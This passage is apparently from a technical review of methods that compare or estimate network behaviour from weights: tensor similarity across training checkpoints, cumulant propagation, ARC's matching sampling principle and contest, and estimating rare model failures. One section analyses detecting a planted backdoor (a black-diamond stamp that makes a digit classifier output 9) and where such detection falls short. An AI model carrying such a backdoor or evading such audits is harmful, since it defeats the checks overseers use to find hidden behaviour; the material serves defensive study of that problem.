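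To find out only whether two polynomial networks compute the same function, it's easier to run them, because two different polynomials can agree on only a tiny share of all inputs. If every input is a random whole number from 1 to a million and the arithmetic is exact, two different polynomials of degree 8 will agree with a probability of at most 8 in a million. Two independent trials reduce this to less than one in ten billion. The inputs have to come from the whole space, since photographs could miss a difference like the one in x₃. This test would also recognise the two versions of x₁²x₂² as the same function.

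Measuring *how* similar two deep networks are takes many more samples, because the outputs of high-degree polynomials vary enormously. To estimate a network's average squared output to within a standard error of 10%, we need about 1,070 Gaussian inputs if the output is x². If it is x⁸, we need about 4.7 million. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives a general limit for a polynomial f of degree k:

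average of f⁴ ≤ 9ᵏ × (average of f²)²

The factor 9ᵏ is 81 for degree 2 and about 43 million for degree 8. Most trained networks are probably less extreme than x⁸, but a calculation from weights could save the most work when the factor is large.

### Tracking changes during training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity by comparing checkpoints from four training experiments. In three of them, the network had a single bilinear layer.

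A house-number classifier was first trained on the digits 0 to 4, and the remaining digits were then added one at a time. After a control stage with no change to the data, the 9s were removed, which made the network forget them, and then put back. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without. Comparisons of outputs or raw weight matrices separated them much less clearly.

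They could also compare the part of the tensor that produces one digit's score. After forgetting, the part for 9 resembled the one from before the network had trained on any 9s, and was nearly unrelated to the ones from the stages that included 9s. The parts for the other digits barely changed. The control stage grouped with the other stages that included 9s, so extra training was not enough to cause the split.

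The researchers also trained another classifier from a different random start and on different photographs, then subtracted the weight tensor it had before learning 9 from the one it had afterwards. The similarity between this difference and the first network fell when that network forgot 9 and recovered when it relearned 9. This suggests that the measure can detect a learned change in a separately trained network, at least when both networks have the same simple architecture.

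Testing the network on photographs of 9s would also have revealed the forgetting. The experiment is useful because the right answer is known, and the measure gave it without photographs.

Another network learned to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Such networks often show "grokking", in which they memorise the training examples and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. The similarity scores divided training into three periods: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. They also showed that the network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples reached 100%.

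That late change can also be seen in the outputs, since the loss, which measures how much probability the network gives to the right answers, kept falling until near the end of training. This task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a comparison on all of them would have had no sampling error. Many Gaussian inputs don't represent a pair of numbers.

The largest test used a language model with two attention layers and about 2.9 million weights. It had no MLP layers, and its attention multiplied two linear attention patterns instead of using softmax. Each layer was a polynomial of degree 5, so the two together had degree 25. The researchers saved 101 checkpoints while the model trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. Existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, but tensor similarity showed several periods with sharp transitions between them. The model's ability to predict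 short, common sequences of tokens also kept changing for most of training. The paper does not identify what changed at each transition.

One of the existing measures compared the model's outputs on random Gaussian inputs. If tensor similarity were the same average calculated exactly, the two should have agreed apart from sampling error, but they didn't. Sampling error can be very large for a polynomial of degree 25, which may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers also scaled the Gaussian inputs to match real ones, and the recursion leaves out some pairings, so either of these may contribute too. Until the reason is known, it is hard to say whether the extra transitions are changes that sampling missed or a product of how the score is calculated.

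### The backdoor in the house-number classifier

The best test of a comparison without data is the backdoor that makes the house-number classifier output 9 when a photograph is stamped with a black diamond. The backdoor works on 96% of stamped photographs, but the classifier's accuracy on clean ones did not reveal it.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues split the checkpoints into those from before the attack and those from after it, and compared every pair. They then subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average within them. A score of zero means the measure doesn't separate the groups.

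| Comparison | Separation | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean photographs | 0.09 | Clean photographs |
| Cosine between raw weight matrices | 0.15 | Both sets of weights |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 | Both sets of weights |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 | Both sets of weights and the attacked digit |
| Outputs on stamped photographs | 0.62 | Photographs and the trigger |

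Among the methods that required no knowledge of the attack, tensor similarity gave the clearest separation. An analyst who doesn't know which digit is under attack can score all ten and look for the largest change, so the 0.43 may also be achievable in practice, though the paper doesn't give the other nine scores. Once the trigger was known, however, running the network worked better than either calculation from the weights. Running it on a few stamped photographs would also have shown what the network does, which a similarity score can't.

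These numbers are only a rough guide, because they come from one attack on one small classifier and the separation score doesn't account for how much each measure normally varies. For example, if output similarity on clean photographs normally varies by no more than 0.01, but tensor similarity often varies by 0.2 between harmless checkpoints, then a drop of 0.09 in output similarity would be easier to notice than a drop of 0.24 in tensor similarity.

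The experiment also doesn't test samples of Gaussian inputs, which would help to explain the result. It compares a calculation over Gaussian inputs with samples of clean photographs, so both the method and the input distribution differ. A Gaussian input to this classifier looks like television static and nearly always has some light and dark pixels where the diamond goes. For a single layer, the cosine between outputs on static should converge to the exact Gaussian similarity as the sample grows. Most of the advantage over clean photographs may therefore come from the choice of inputs, with the weights providing a faster and more precise way to calculate the average.

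An auditor who downloads a suspicious model would face a harder problem than the researchers did, because there is usually no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. The auditor could train a clean model for comparison, but would then need to know how different two clean models normally are. The comparison produces only a single number or one number per digit, so even a clear warning would not identify the trigger. For a one-layer network, the obvious next step would be to subtract the two matrices for the digit 9 and look for the diamond in the leading eigenvectors of the difference. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't report trying this, and they acknowledge that their experiments are stronger on detecting changes than on tracing them to particular components.

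### Real inputs are not Gaussian

The choice of a Gaussian determines how much each difference between the networks counts towards tensor similarity, even though Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the measure "data-free". Under a standard Gaussian, every pixel varies by the same amount and independently of its neighbours, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar and some patterns hardly ever occur.

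The difference matters because networks learn from structure that a Gaussian lacks. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) notes that image networks typically learn edge detectors in their first layer. Independent component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data is least Gaussian, finds similar detectors in the same images. In the three networks the paper examines, the learned directions became sharply less Gaussian between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. A Gaussian average gives these directions no special weight, so a difference between two networks' edge detectors counts no more than a difference in their responses to static.

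To see how much the choice of distribution matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small bilinear networks to identify the second-highest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. They compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on the kind of data they were trained on, across 14 checkpoints and five random starts. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including some that were skewed or had correlated inputs.

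It was only 0.61 for a distribution in which the fourth number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-highest, so the networks learned never to choose it, and many of their weights had no effect on the answer. This exception may be more relevant to photographs than the eight successes, because an image has hundreds of pixels instead of four numbers, and some pixels can be blank in almost every example, as in the MNIST digits. The test was also undemanding because the networks answered correctly only about half the time or less on the six distributions that are symmetric around zero, since a single bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x.

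The choice of a Gaussian matters more when the network's degree is high. If x is drawn from a standard Gaussian and a network outputs x⁸, half of its average squared output comes from values of x beyond about ±4, which occur roughly once in 19,000 draws. For deep networks, an exact Gaussian similarity could therefore depend mostly on unusually large inputs, which may be nothing like those the network receives.

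We could make the comparison more realistic by starting the recursion with the covariance matrix of the real data instead of the identity matrix, which would weight each direction by how much the data vary along it. But this requires data, and it brings back the problem tensor similarity was meant to avoid. If x₃ has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the Gaussian similarity between 2x₁x₂ and 2x₁x₂ + 5x₃² rises from 0.225 to 0.999. If x₃ never varies, the similarity is 1.

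Comparing outputs on representative data is therefore the better way to tell whether two networks will behave alike in normal use. The standard Gaussian is more useful when the concern is inputs that such data leaves out, such as those that trigger a backdoor. Even then, a low score may reflect a difference that no input will ever expose, and finding out whether it does takes further work.

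## Estimating an ordinary network's average output from its weights

Ordinary networks apply an activation function such as ReLU between their matrix multiplications, so they are not polynomials. With more than one hidden layer, there is no practical formula for the exact average output, but researchers can still calculate an approximate one from the weights. The best-developed method is cumulant propagation, which carries a short description of the activations' distribution from each layer to the next.

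### Why ReLU blocks the exact calculation

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with ReLU activations and no biases, each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies ReLU to every result. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, each unit in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum of them, which is also Gaussian. When that sum has standard deviation σ, the unit's average after ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. If the network has only one hidden layer, multiplying these averages by the output weights gives its exact average output.

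A unit in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, which is not Gaussian. The unit's average output depends on the whole shape of this distribution, because ReLU keeps the positive part of its input and sets the rest to zero. If the unit squared its input instead, the input's mean and variance would be enough to compute the average.

An analyst could instead divide the inputs into regions within which each unit is either always on or always off. The network is linear in each region, so the average is a sum of integrals of linear functions. But a layer of 256 units with 256 inputs generally has 2²⁵⁶ regions, or about 10⁷⁷.

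### Following cumulants through the layers

Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They start from the idea that a sensible estimate can go beyond what anyone can prove. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The only proven limits on the product AB are 0 and 1, whose midpoint is ½. If we treat A and B as independent coin flips until someone points out a connection, we estimate AB as ¼, which is much more reasonable.

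Cumulants measure such connections. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. For a single variable, the third-order cumulant is the average cube of its deviation from the mean, which shows how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth-order one is the average fourth power of that deviation minus three times the squared variance, and it is positive when extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. Cumulants of three or more different variables measure how they vary together beyond what their covariances explain. In a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

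The analyst chooses a maximum order K and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the input distribution. For standard Gaussian inputs, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. A higher-order cumulant tensor takes one multiplication by W for each of its indices. This step adds no error.
3. Expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, and use the expansion to calculate the cumulants of its outputs.
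4. Drop the cumulants above order K and the smaller terms of the expansion.
5. Repeat for the next layer. The mean at the last layer is the estimate.

The Hermite polynomials begin with 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. The product of any two different ones averages zero over a standard Gaussian, so we can calculate each coefficient separately. For ReLU, the expansion is

ReLU(t) = 0.399 + 0.5·t + 0.199·(t² − 1) − 0.017·(t⁴ − 6t² + 3) + …

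If a unit's input has another mean or variance, the coefficients change to fit it.

### Two ReLU units

Suppose two units receive standard Gaussian inputs with correlation ρ. Each unit's average output is 0.399. Hermite polynomials of different degrees contribute nothing jointly, so the covariance of the outputs is a sum with one term per degree:

covariance = 0.25ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

For ρ = 0.5, the first two terms are 0.1250 and 0.0199, which sum to 0.1449. The exact value is (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1)/(2π), or 0.1453.

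The version with K = 2, called covariance propagation, uses only the first term for pairs of different units. Here that gives 0.125, which is 14% too low. The error is much smaller in a wide network with random weights, because the correlation between two units is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width. At width 256 that is about 0.06, and the second term is 2% of the first.

But every unit has a correlation of 1 with itself, however wide the network is. The first term alone would give a variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore calculate variances exactly and treat higher-order cumulants with repeated units in a similar way. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and the method performed worse than sampling.

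Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts one of the two outputs from the other and applies ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 2 × (0.341 − 0.145), or 0.391. Treating it as Gaussian gives an average of 0.249 after ReLU, which is 25% higher than the true average of 0.199. Using 0.1449 for the covariance instead of the exact value changes the estimate by only 0.0003. Nearly all of the error comes from the Gaussian assumption, since the difference is exactly zero a third of the time, when both units are off.

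Including higher cumulants removes part of this error. The third is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth, which is 0.30, lowers the estimate from 0.249 to 0.229. Adding more inputs reduces the error much further. If the unit sums 256 independent differences like this one, the sum is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the same approximation is off by only about 0.03%.

### Why width makes the method cheaper than sampling

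Wu and colleagues prove that, for random weights and a fixed number of layers, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. To get an error of about ε, the analyst picks the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε².

A K-th order cumulant tensor has nᴷ entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Since K is the smallest order that suffices, nᴷ⁻¹ is less than 1/ε², so the total is at most about n²/ε² operations. Sampling also takes about n²/ε² operations, because it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. Wu and colleagues then found a way to store the tensors of third and higher order as products of smaller pieces, which reduces the total by a factor of n, to about n/ε², if ε is at most of order 1/n.

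These theorems cover activation functions that are polynomials. The average output of such a network can also be computed exactly in principle, but a deep one has far too many coefficients to add up. Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to other functions, including ReLU. The theorems also require weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, a standard way to set weights before training, and they average the squared error over such networks. The formulas omit constants that depend on depth and K, so the theorems guarantee that the method beats sampling at some width, but we can't calculate that width from them.

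The table gives the approximate number of operations each order requires for a ReLU network with four hidden layers of width 256, based on the operation counts in the paper. The figures assume the more efficient form of storage where it applies.

| Highest order K | Operations | Inputs that sampling could run for the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million | 2 |
| 2 | 480 million | 730 |
| 3 | 11 billion | 16,000 |
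| 4 | 2.1 trillion | 3.2 million |

The third-order method therefore has to be more accurate than a sample of about 16,000 inputs to be worth using.

### Results on random ReLU networks

Wu and colleagues tested networks with up to 12 hidden layers and widths up to 256. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of their method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the versions with K of 4 or more did worse than sampling. Results were similar for networks that used GELU or tanh, two smoother activation functions.

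The estimate gets less accurate with depth because each layer's approximation error passes into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by 4 for K = 2 and by 16 for K = 4. In narrow networks, raising K can even make the estimate worse. Sampling doesn't build up approximation error across layers, since it runs the actual network.

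They also compared their method with quasi-Monte Carlo, which runs the network on inputs spread more evenly than random ones. Even spacing can help a lot in one dimension. For the small network max(0, 2x + 1), the evenly spaced inputs −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 give an average output of 1.125, the exact answer, while two random sets of four inputs gave 1.15 and 0.8. The exact match is partly luck, because the kink at −½ lies midway between two of the inputs. But in 256 dimensions, it would take 2²⁵⁶ inputs to include just one for every combination of positive and negative coordinates. Quasi-Monte Carlo reduced the error by a factor of only 1 to 10 compared with ordinary sampling.

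These comparisons count operations, and the method does worse when measured by running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling in practice, though it still outperforms sampling with two hidden layers. A small share of the operations, which the researchers wrote in plain Python, takes most of the running time. The code also repeats work that the published counts leave out. A fourth-order tensor contains each cumulant many times, with its indices in different orders, so a program that exploited this could multiply the tensor by the weights with about a sixth of the operations. The counts assume such a program, although nobody had written one. Better code could presumably close much of the gap, but someone choosing a method today should compare running times.

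A mechanistic estimate also has a gradient, so it can be used to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a small "student" MLP to reproduce a random "teacher" twice as wide. At each step they estimated the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs by covariance propagation, then adjusted the student's weights to reduce it. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than one trained on random batches of 36 inputs, which took about the same amount of computation per step.

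One likely reason is that a batch's sampling error changes at every step and partly averages out over training. The mechanistic estimate has no random error, but its bias can repeatedly push the weights in the same wrong direction. Training also moves the student away from the random weights for which the method works best.

### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these results. Entrants could use any method, but had to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks within a fixed number of operations. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

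The first competitive phase used networks of width 256 with 32 hidden layers and allowed enough computation for about 65,000 ordinary runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. This is consistent with the theorems, which hold the depth fixed while the width grows. The budget also mattered, since by the paper's operation counts, third-order propagation would have needed about twice the computation the rules allowed.

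*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that one team's third-order propagation reduced the error 46-fold at a depth of 4 but only 1.3-fold at 32, where it was also unstable. Another team multiplied its covariance-propagation estimate by a fixed 0.992 and cut the squared error by about two thirds. A fixed correction works only if the method errs in the same direction on most networks. The survey covers few of the strongest entries, because the participants at the top of the leaderboard published nothing.

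Entrants disagreed about how far weight-based methods had fallen behind sampling. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* reports rough parity at this width and depth. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that plain sampling beat its weight-based estimator by a factor of 4.4, and the census includes a comparison with a factor of about 40. These entrants used different estimators, and probably different amounts of sampling, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The first entry also reports that the depth at which sampling starts to outperform the weight-based method rises with width, from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

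For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance. *Complementary errors beat either branch* describes an entry that averaged two estimates, with a weight of 0.75 on a form of covariance propagation and 0.25 on sampling. The two estimates' errors had a correlation of only 0.04, and combining the estimates improved the score by 25%. If the errors are uncorrelated, these weights are optimal when covariance propagation has a third of sampling's squared error, and the combined estimate's squared error is then 25% lower than that of covariance propagation alone. This suggests that covariance propagation was more accurate than sampling on these networks.

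A weight-based estimate can also correct a sampled one. Suppose some hidden units have a higher average on the sampled inputs than in the weight-based estimate. If the output tends to rise with those units, the sampled output is probably too high, and we can lower it in proportion. Statisticians call this the method of control variates. In the first phase, one team applied it to activations from the sixth layer and reduced the squared error by a factor of 2.4.

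### The matching sampling principle

ARC's larger conjecture concerns all networks, including trained ones. It holds that a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as sampling if it receives a suitable explanation of the network. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. In a first version, it says that for every architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation no longer than a constant times the weights, such that for every ε the estimator

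- takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network,
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, and
- is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe the performance of a random sample of 1/ε² inputs.

This version is too easy to satisfy because the explanation could include the average output, and the estimator could copy it without using any information about how the network works. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly drawn context, and ARC averages its squared error over contexts. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, so an explanation the size of the network cannot list the average output for each one and has to contain information that helps estimate all of these averages.

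The third condition has no formal definition. ARC describes it as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Sampling is a form of induction because it relies on that assumption, whereas a mechanistic estimator has to deduce its answer from the network's structure. This is why the two methods give such different estimates for a network that has returned 1 on all hundred inputs checked.

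Sampling and mechanistic estimation can both use random checks, but they treat the unchecked cases differently. In an example from number theory, each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 random numbers add up to 40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000, which gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimator is based on the presumption that the scores behave like independent coin flips, so the unchecked scores should cancel. It divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the second estimate is better. If the presumption were badly wrong, the sampler's estimate would be better.

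### Arguments for and against the principle

ARC argues mainly that a pattern too large to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can identify. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a rough calculation predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and slightly under half of their 1,024 combinations produce a 1. Once an explanation identifies those ten bits, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average.

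With only 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and treat the rest as evenly split. The typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random inputs. The advantage is modest because the unchecked outputs have no pattern to explain. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general, but hopes to beat it by a wide margin on networks with a lot of structure.

The history of science provides some support for the principle. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation they could state precisely. But a good explanation might exist and still be too hard to find, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which finding the explanation takes at most about as long as training the network. Christiano considers this the riskier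 part and thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding explanations is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

The conjecture also has implications that are hard to believe. For example, Wu and colleagues point out that one should be able to estimate how often one chess program beats another from the rules of chess and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play. Someone could also scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code would reveal more than running it does. If the same is possible for a network's weights, a method that reads only the finished weights will fail on some networks. ARC would address this by watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms, which an auditor who receives only the finished network could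 not do.

The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" makes the principle hard to test. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on which methods count as mechanistic to guide their work. But if an estimator fails, they can always reply that it lacked the right explanation, so the principle is hard to refute in general. Individual cases are easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a given estimator beats sampling on a given class of networks.

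### From random to trained networks

The 256 differences in the earlier example show why training matters. When they are independent, their sum is nearly Gaussian and the estimate is off by about 0.03%. If training makes all 256 compute the same thing, their sum is 256 times a single difference. Its distribution has the same shape as that of a single difference, so the estimate is again 25% too high and extra width no longer helps. This change causes no comparable problem for sampling, because the accuracy of sampling depends only on the variance of the output and the number of inputs.

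Real training produces subtler dependencies than exact copies, but the problem is similar. ARC explains that particular high-order cumulants can become important in a trained network, but the method discards them. Tracking all high-order cumulants would take far too much computation, so the estimator would need advice about which ones to keep. ARC proposes updating this advice at every training step.

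Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues used cumulants to train small models in 2022, on tasks that included the MNIST digits. Fischer's group tracked means and covariances separately for each class of image. Their work shows that covariance propagation can be useful during training, but not that it estimates a trained network's average output better than sampling does.

ARC's first serious attempt, described in 2025, concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and training changes only the weights from it to a single output. The weighted sum of the hidden activations passes through another activation function, so the network's average output depends on the sum's full distribution. Training could choose weights that make the sum's high-order cumulants the largest, so ordinary truncation, which drops those cumulants, is unsafe.

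ARC instead approximates the sum by a high-degree polynomial in the inputs and supplies the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. Each cumulant of the sum is an infinite series of products of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to add up the series by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC reported substantial progress on a faster method but no complete solution. Even a complete solution would not cover networks whose earlier layers have been trained.

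*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, an ARC update from May 2026, covers a wider range of problems, including finding the probability that every unit in a random ReLU layer is on at once and counting the solutions of a random logic formula. The method multiplies the conditions together one at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. It roughly matches or beats sampling on these two problems, apart from logarithmic factors, but still does worse than sampling on a third, estimating the permanent of a random matrix. None of the problems has learned weights, so the results extend ARC's methods but don't show that they work after training.

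Later in 2026, a member of ARC wrote that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure. This is consistent with ARC's failure to match sampling on its trained network of 432 weights. Large models are much harder to analyse in this way. Christiano gives the example of GPT-5.6, a language model, solving randomly generated maths problems. Researchers can measure its success rate by running it, but they cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

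Another difficulty is that the distribution of real inputs has no known formula. ARC accepts that some facts about inputs, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, have to come from data. It proposes fitting a distribution to sampled inputs and then calculating how the network transforms it. For the small network max(0, 2x + 1), suppose we know that x is Gaussian with variance 1 but not that its mean is 0. Estimating the mean from a large sample and calculating the average output from it gives a squared error about 14% lower than averaging the network's outputs on the same inputs. If x is not Gaussian, however, the calculation has an error that more data will not remove.

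## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The probability of a rare output is an average, but estimating it takes far more precision than most averages need.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give two reasons to care about rare outputs. A model may process far more inputs in use than in testing, and at a failure rate of one in a million, a billion requests would produce about a thousand failures. The inputs can also change, especially if someone is trying to make the model misbehave, and a rare failure can then become common.

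### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose we run a network on N independent inputs and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest rate that we can't reject with 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure, and ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion. One failure in N runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/N to about 4.7/N.

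A network's true failure rate also has to be far below the limit for it to pass reliably. If the rate is one in two million, the network has only a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than ruling it out. The standard error, as a fraction of the rate p, is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of runs and Np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100 million runs for a rate of one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event, which leaves a standard error of 48%.

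The limit applies only to the input distribution we sampled, so three million runs without a failure on ordinary conversations do not bound the model's failure rate when users try to trick it.

### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. One success refutes the claim that the model never fails, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. The share of successful attempts doesn't show this either, because a good search concentrates on inputs likely to cause failures. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this point about automated red teaming in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

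In the small network max(0, 2x + 1), the input x = 1 gives an output of 3, so the output can exceed 2.998. How often it does depends on the distribution of x. The probability is 1 in 2,000 if x is uniform between −1 and 1, and about 16% if x is a standard Gaussian.

### Importance sampling

A search can produce an estimate of the rate if we know how much it favours each input. Importance sampling uses this idea:

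1. Choose a new input distribution q under which the rare event is common.
2. Draw inputs from q and run the network on them.
3. Record p(x)/q(x) for each input that causes the event, where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution. Record 0 for the others.
4. Average the recorded numbers.

An input that q makes a thousand times more likely counts for a thousandth as much, so the estimate is correct on average.

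Suppose the small network receives standard Gaussian inputs and we want the probability that its output exceeds 11. This requires x to exceed 5, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about once in 3.5 million draws. If we draw from a Gaussian centred on 5 instead, half the draws exceed 5. We weight each of these by p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the original density to the new one. This weight is e^(12.5 − 5x), which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and falls quickly above it. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 7.5% of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million draws to match that.

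Draws from q may miss some of the failures. If another network failed both above 5 and below −5, its failure rate would be twice as high. But draws centred on 5 would almost never fall below −5, so the estimate and its small error bar would stay the same.

For text, it's hard to know in advance which distribution to sample from. One solution is to approach the event in stages. We draw 1,000 inputs, keep the 100 that come closest to causing the event, and make random variations of those, rejecting any that are further from causing it than all of the 100 were. We then keep the closest tenth of the new set and repeat. If it takes six such steps to reach the event, its probability is about (1/10)⁶, or one in a million.

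Eshra and colleagues used a staged method to estimate how often twelve current language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' weights. But the prompts were strings of tokens generated from random vectors, which hardly resemble what people type. The estimates also changed when the researchers used a different language model to turn the vectors into tokens. They therefore recommend using the estimates to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict failure rates in use.

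Importance sampling can also be applied to a model's answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a fixed prompt has some chance of producing a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples answers from the altered model, and reweights them. The method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

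### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tested methods that don't need such inputs, which they call activation extrapolation. These methods fit a distribution to the activations from ordinary runs and calculate how much of its probability lies in the region that would produce the rare output.

In the simplest version, we record how far the rare output's score falls below the highest score. If this gap has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, it must fall five standard deviations below its mean to reach zero. If the gap follows a bell curve, the probability of this is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A few hundred runs are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation fairly well, but they give almost no evidence about whether the bell curve is accurate that far from the mean.

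An approximation can be excellent for average outputs and still be poor for rare ones, because a small departure from a Gaussian can greatly change the probability of extreme values. For example, a gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.1 looks almost symmetric. If we rescale it to mean 0 and variance 1 and pass it through a ReLU, the average output differs from that of a Gaussian by only 0.02%. But values more than five standard deviations above the mean are almost six times as common as under a Gaussian.

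Wu and Hilton's better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), makes a weaker assumption. It splits the activation vector just before the network's final matrix into a part along a direction that favours the rare output and a part containing everything else. It then pairs the first part from each run with the second part from every run, and counts how many pairs would produce the rare output.

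Suppose the output requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual once in 1,000 runs. In 10,000 runs, we would see each about ten times but probably never both at once. Pairing the first part from each run with the second part from every run gives 100 million pairs, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 have both parts unusual. The estimate is one in a million, which is correct if the parts are independent. QLD chooses parts that are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. The method also has no advantage over ordinary sampling if the output depends on only one part.

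### Wu and Hilton's comparison

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words, Spanish tokens or hexadecimal characters, and drew each token independently. The rare event was the model giving its highest score to one particular token out of 48,262.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of about 65,536 runs, which is too few for ordinary sampling to estimate such small probabilities well, so they used the best constant guess in place of ordinary sampling.

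Their main error measure was the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The table gives average losses (lower is better). The last column converts their second measure, the squared error of the logarithm, into a typical error factor.

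| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Typical error, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| Gaussian extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

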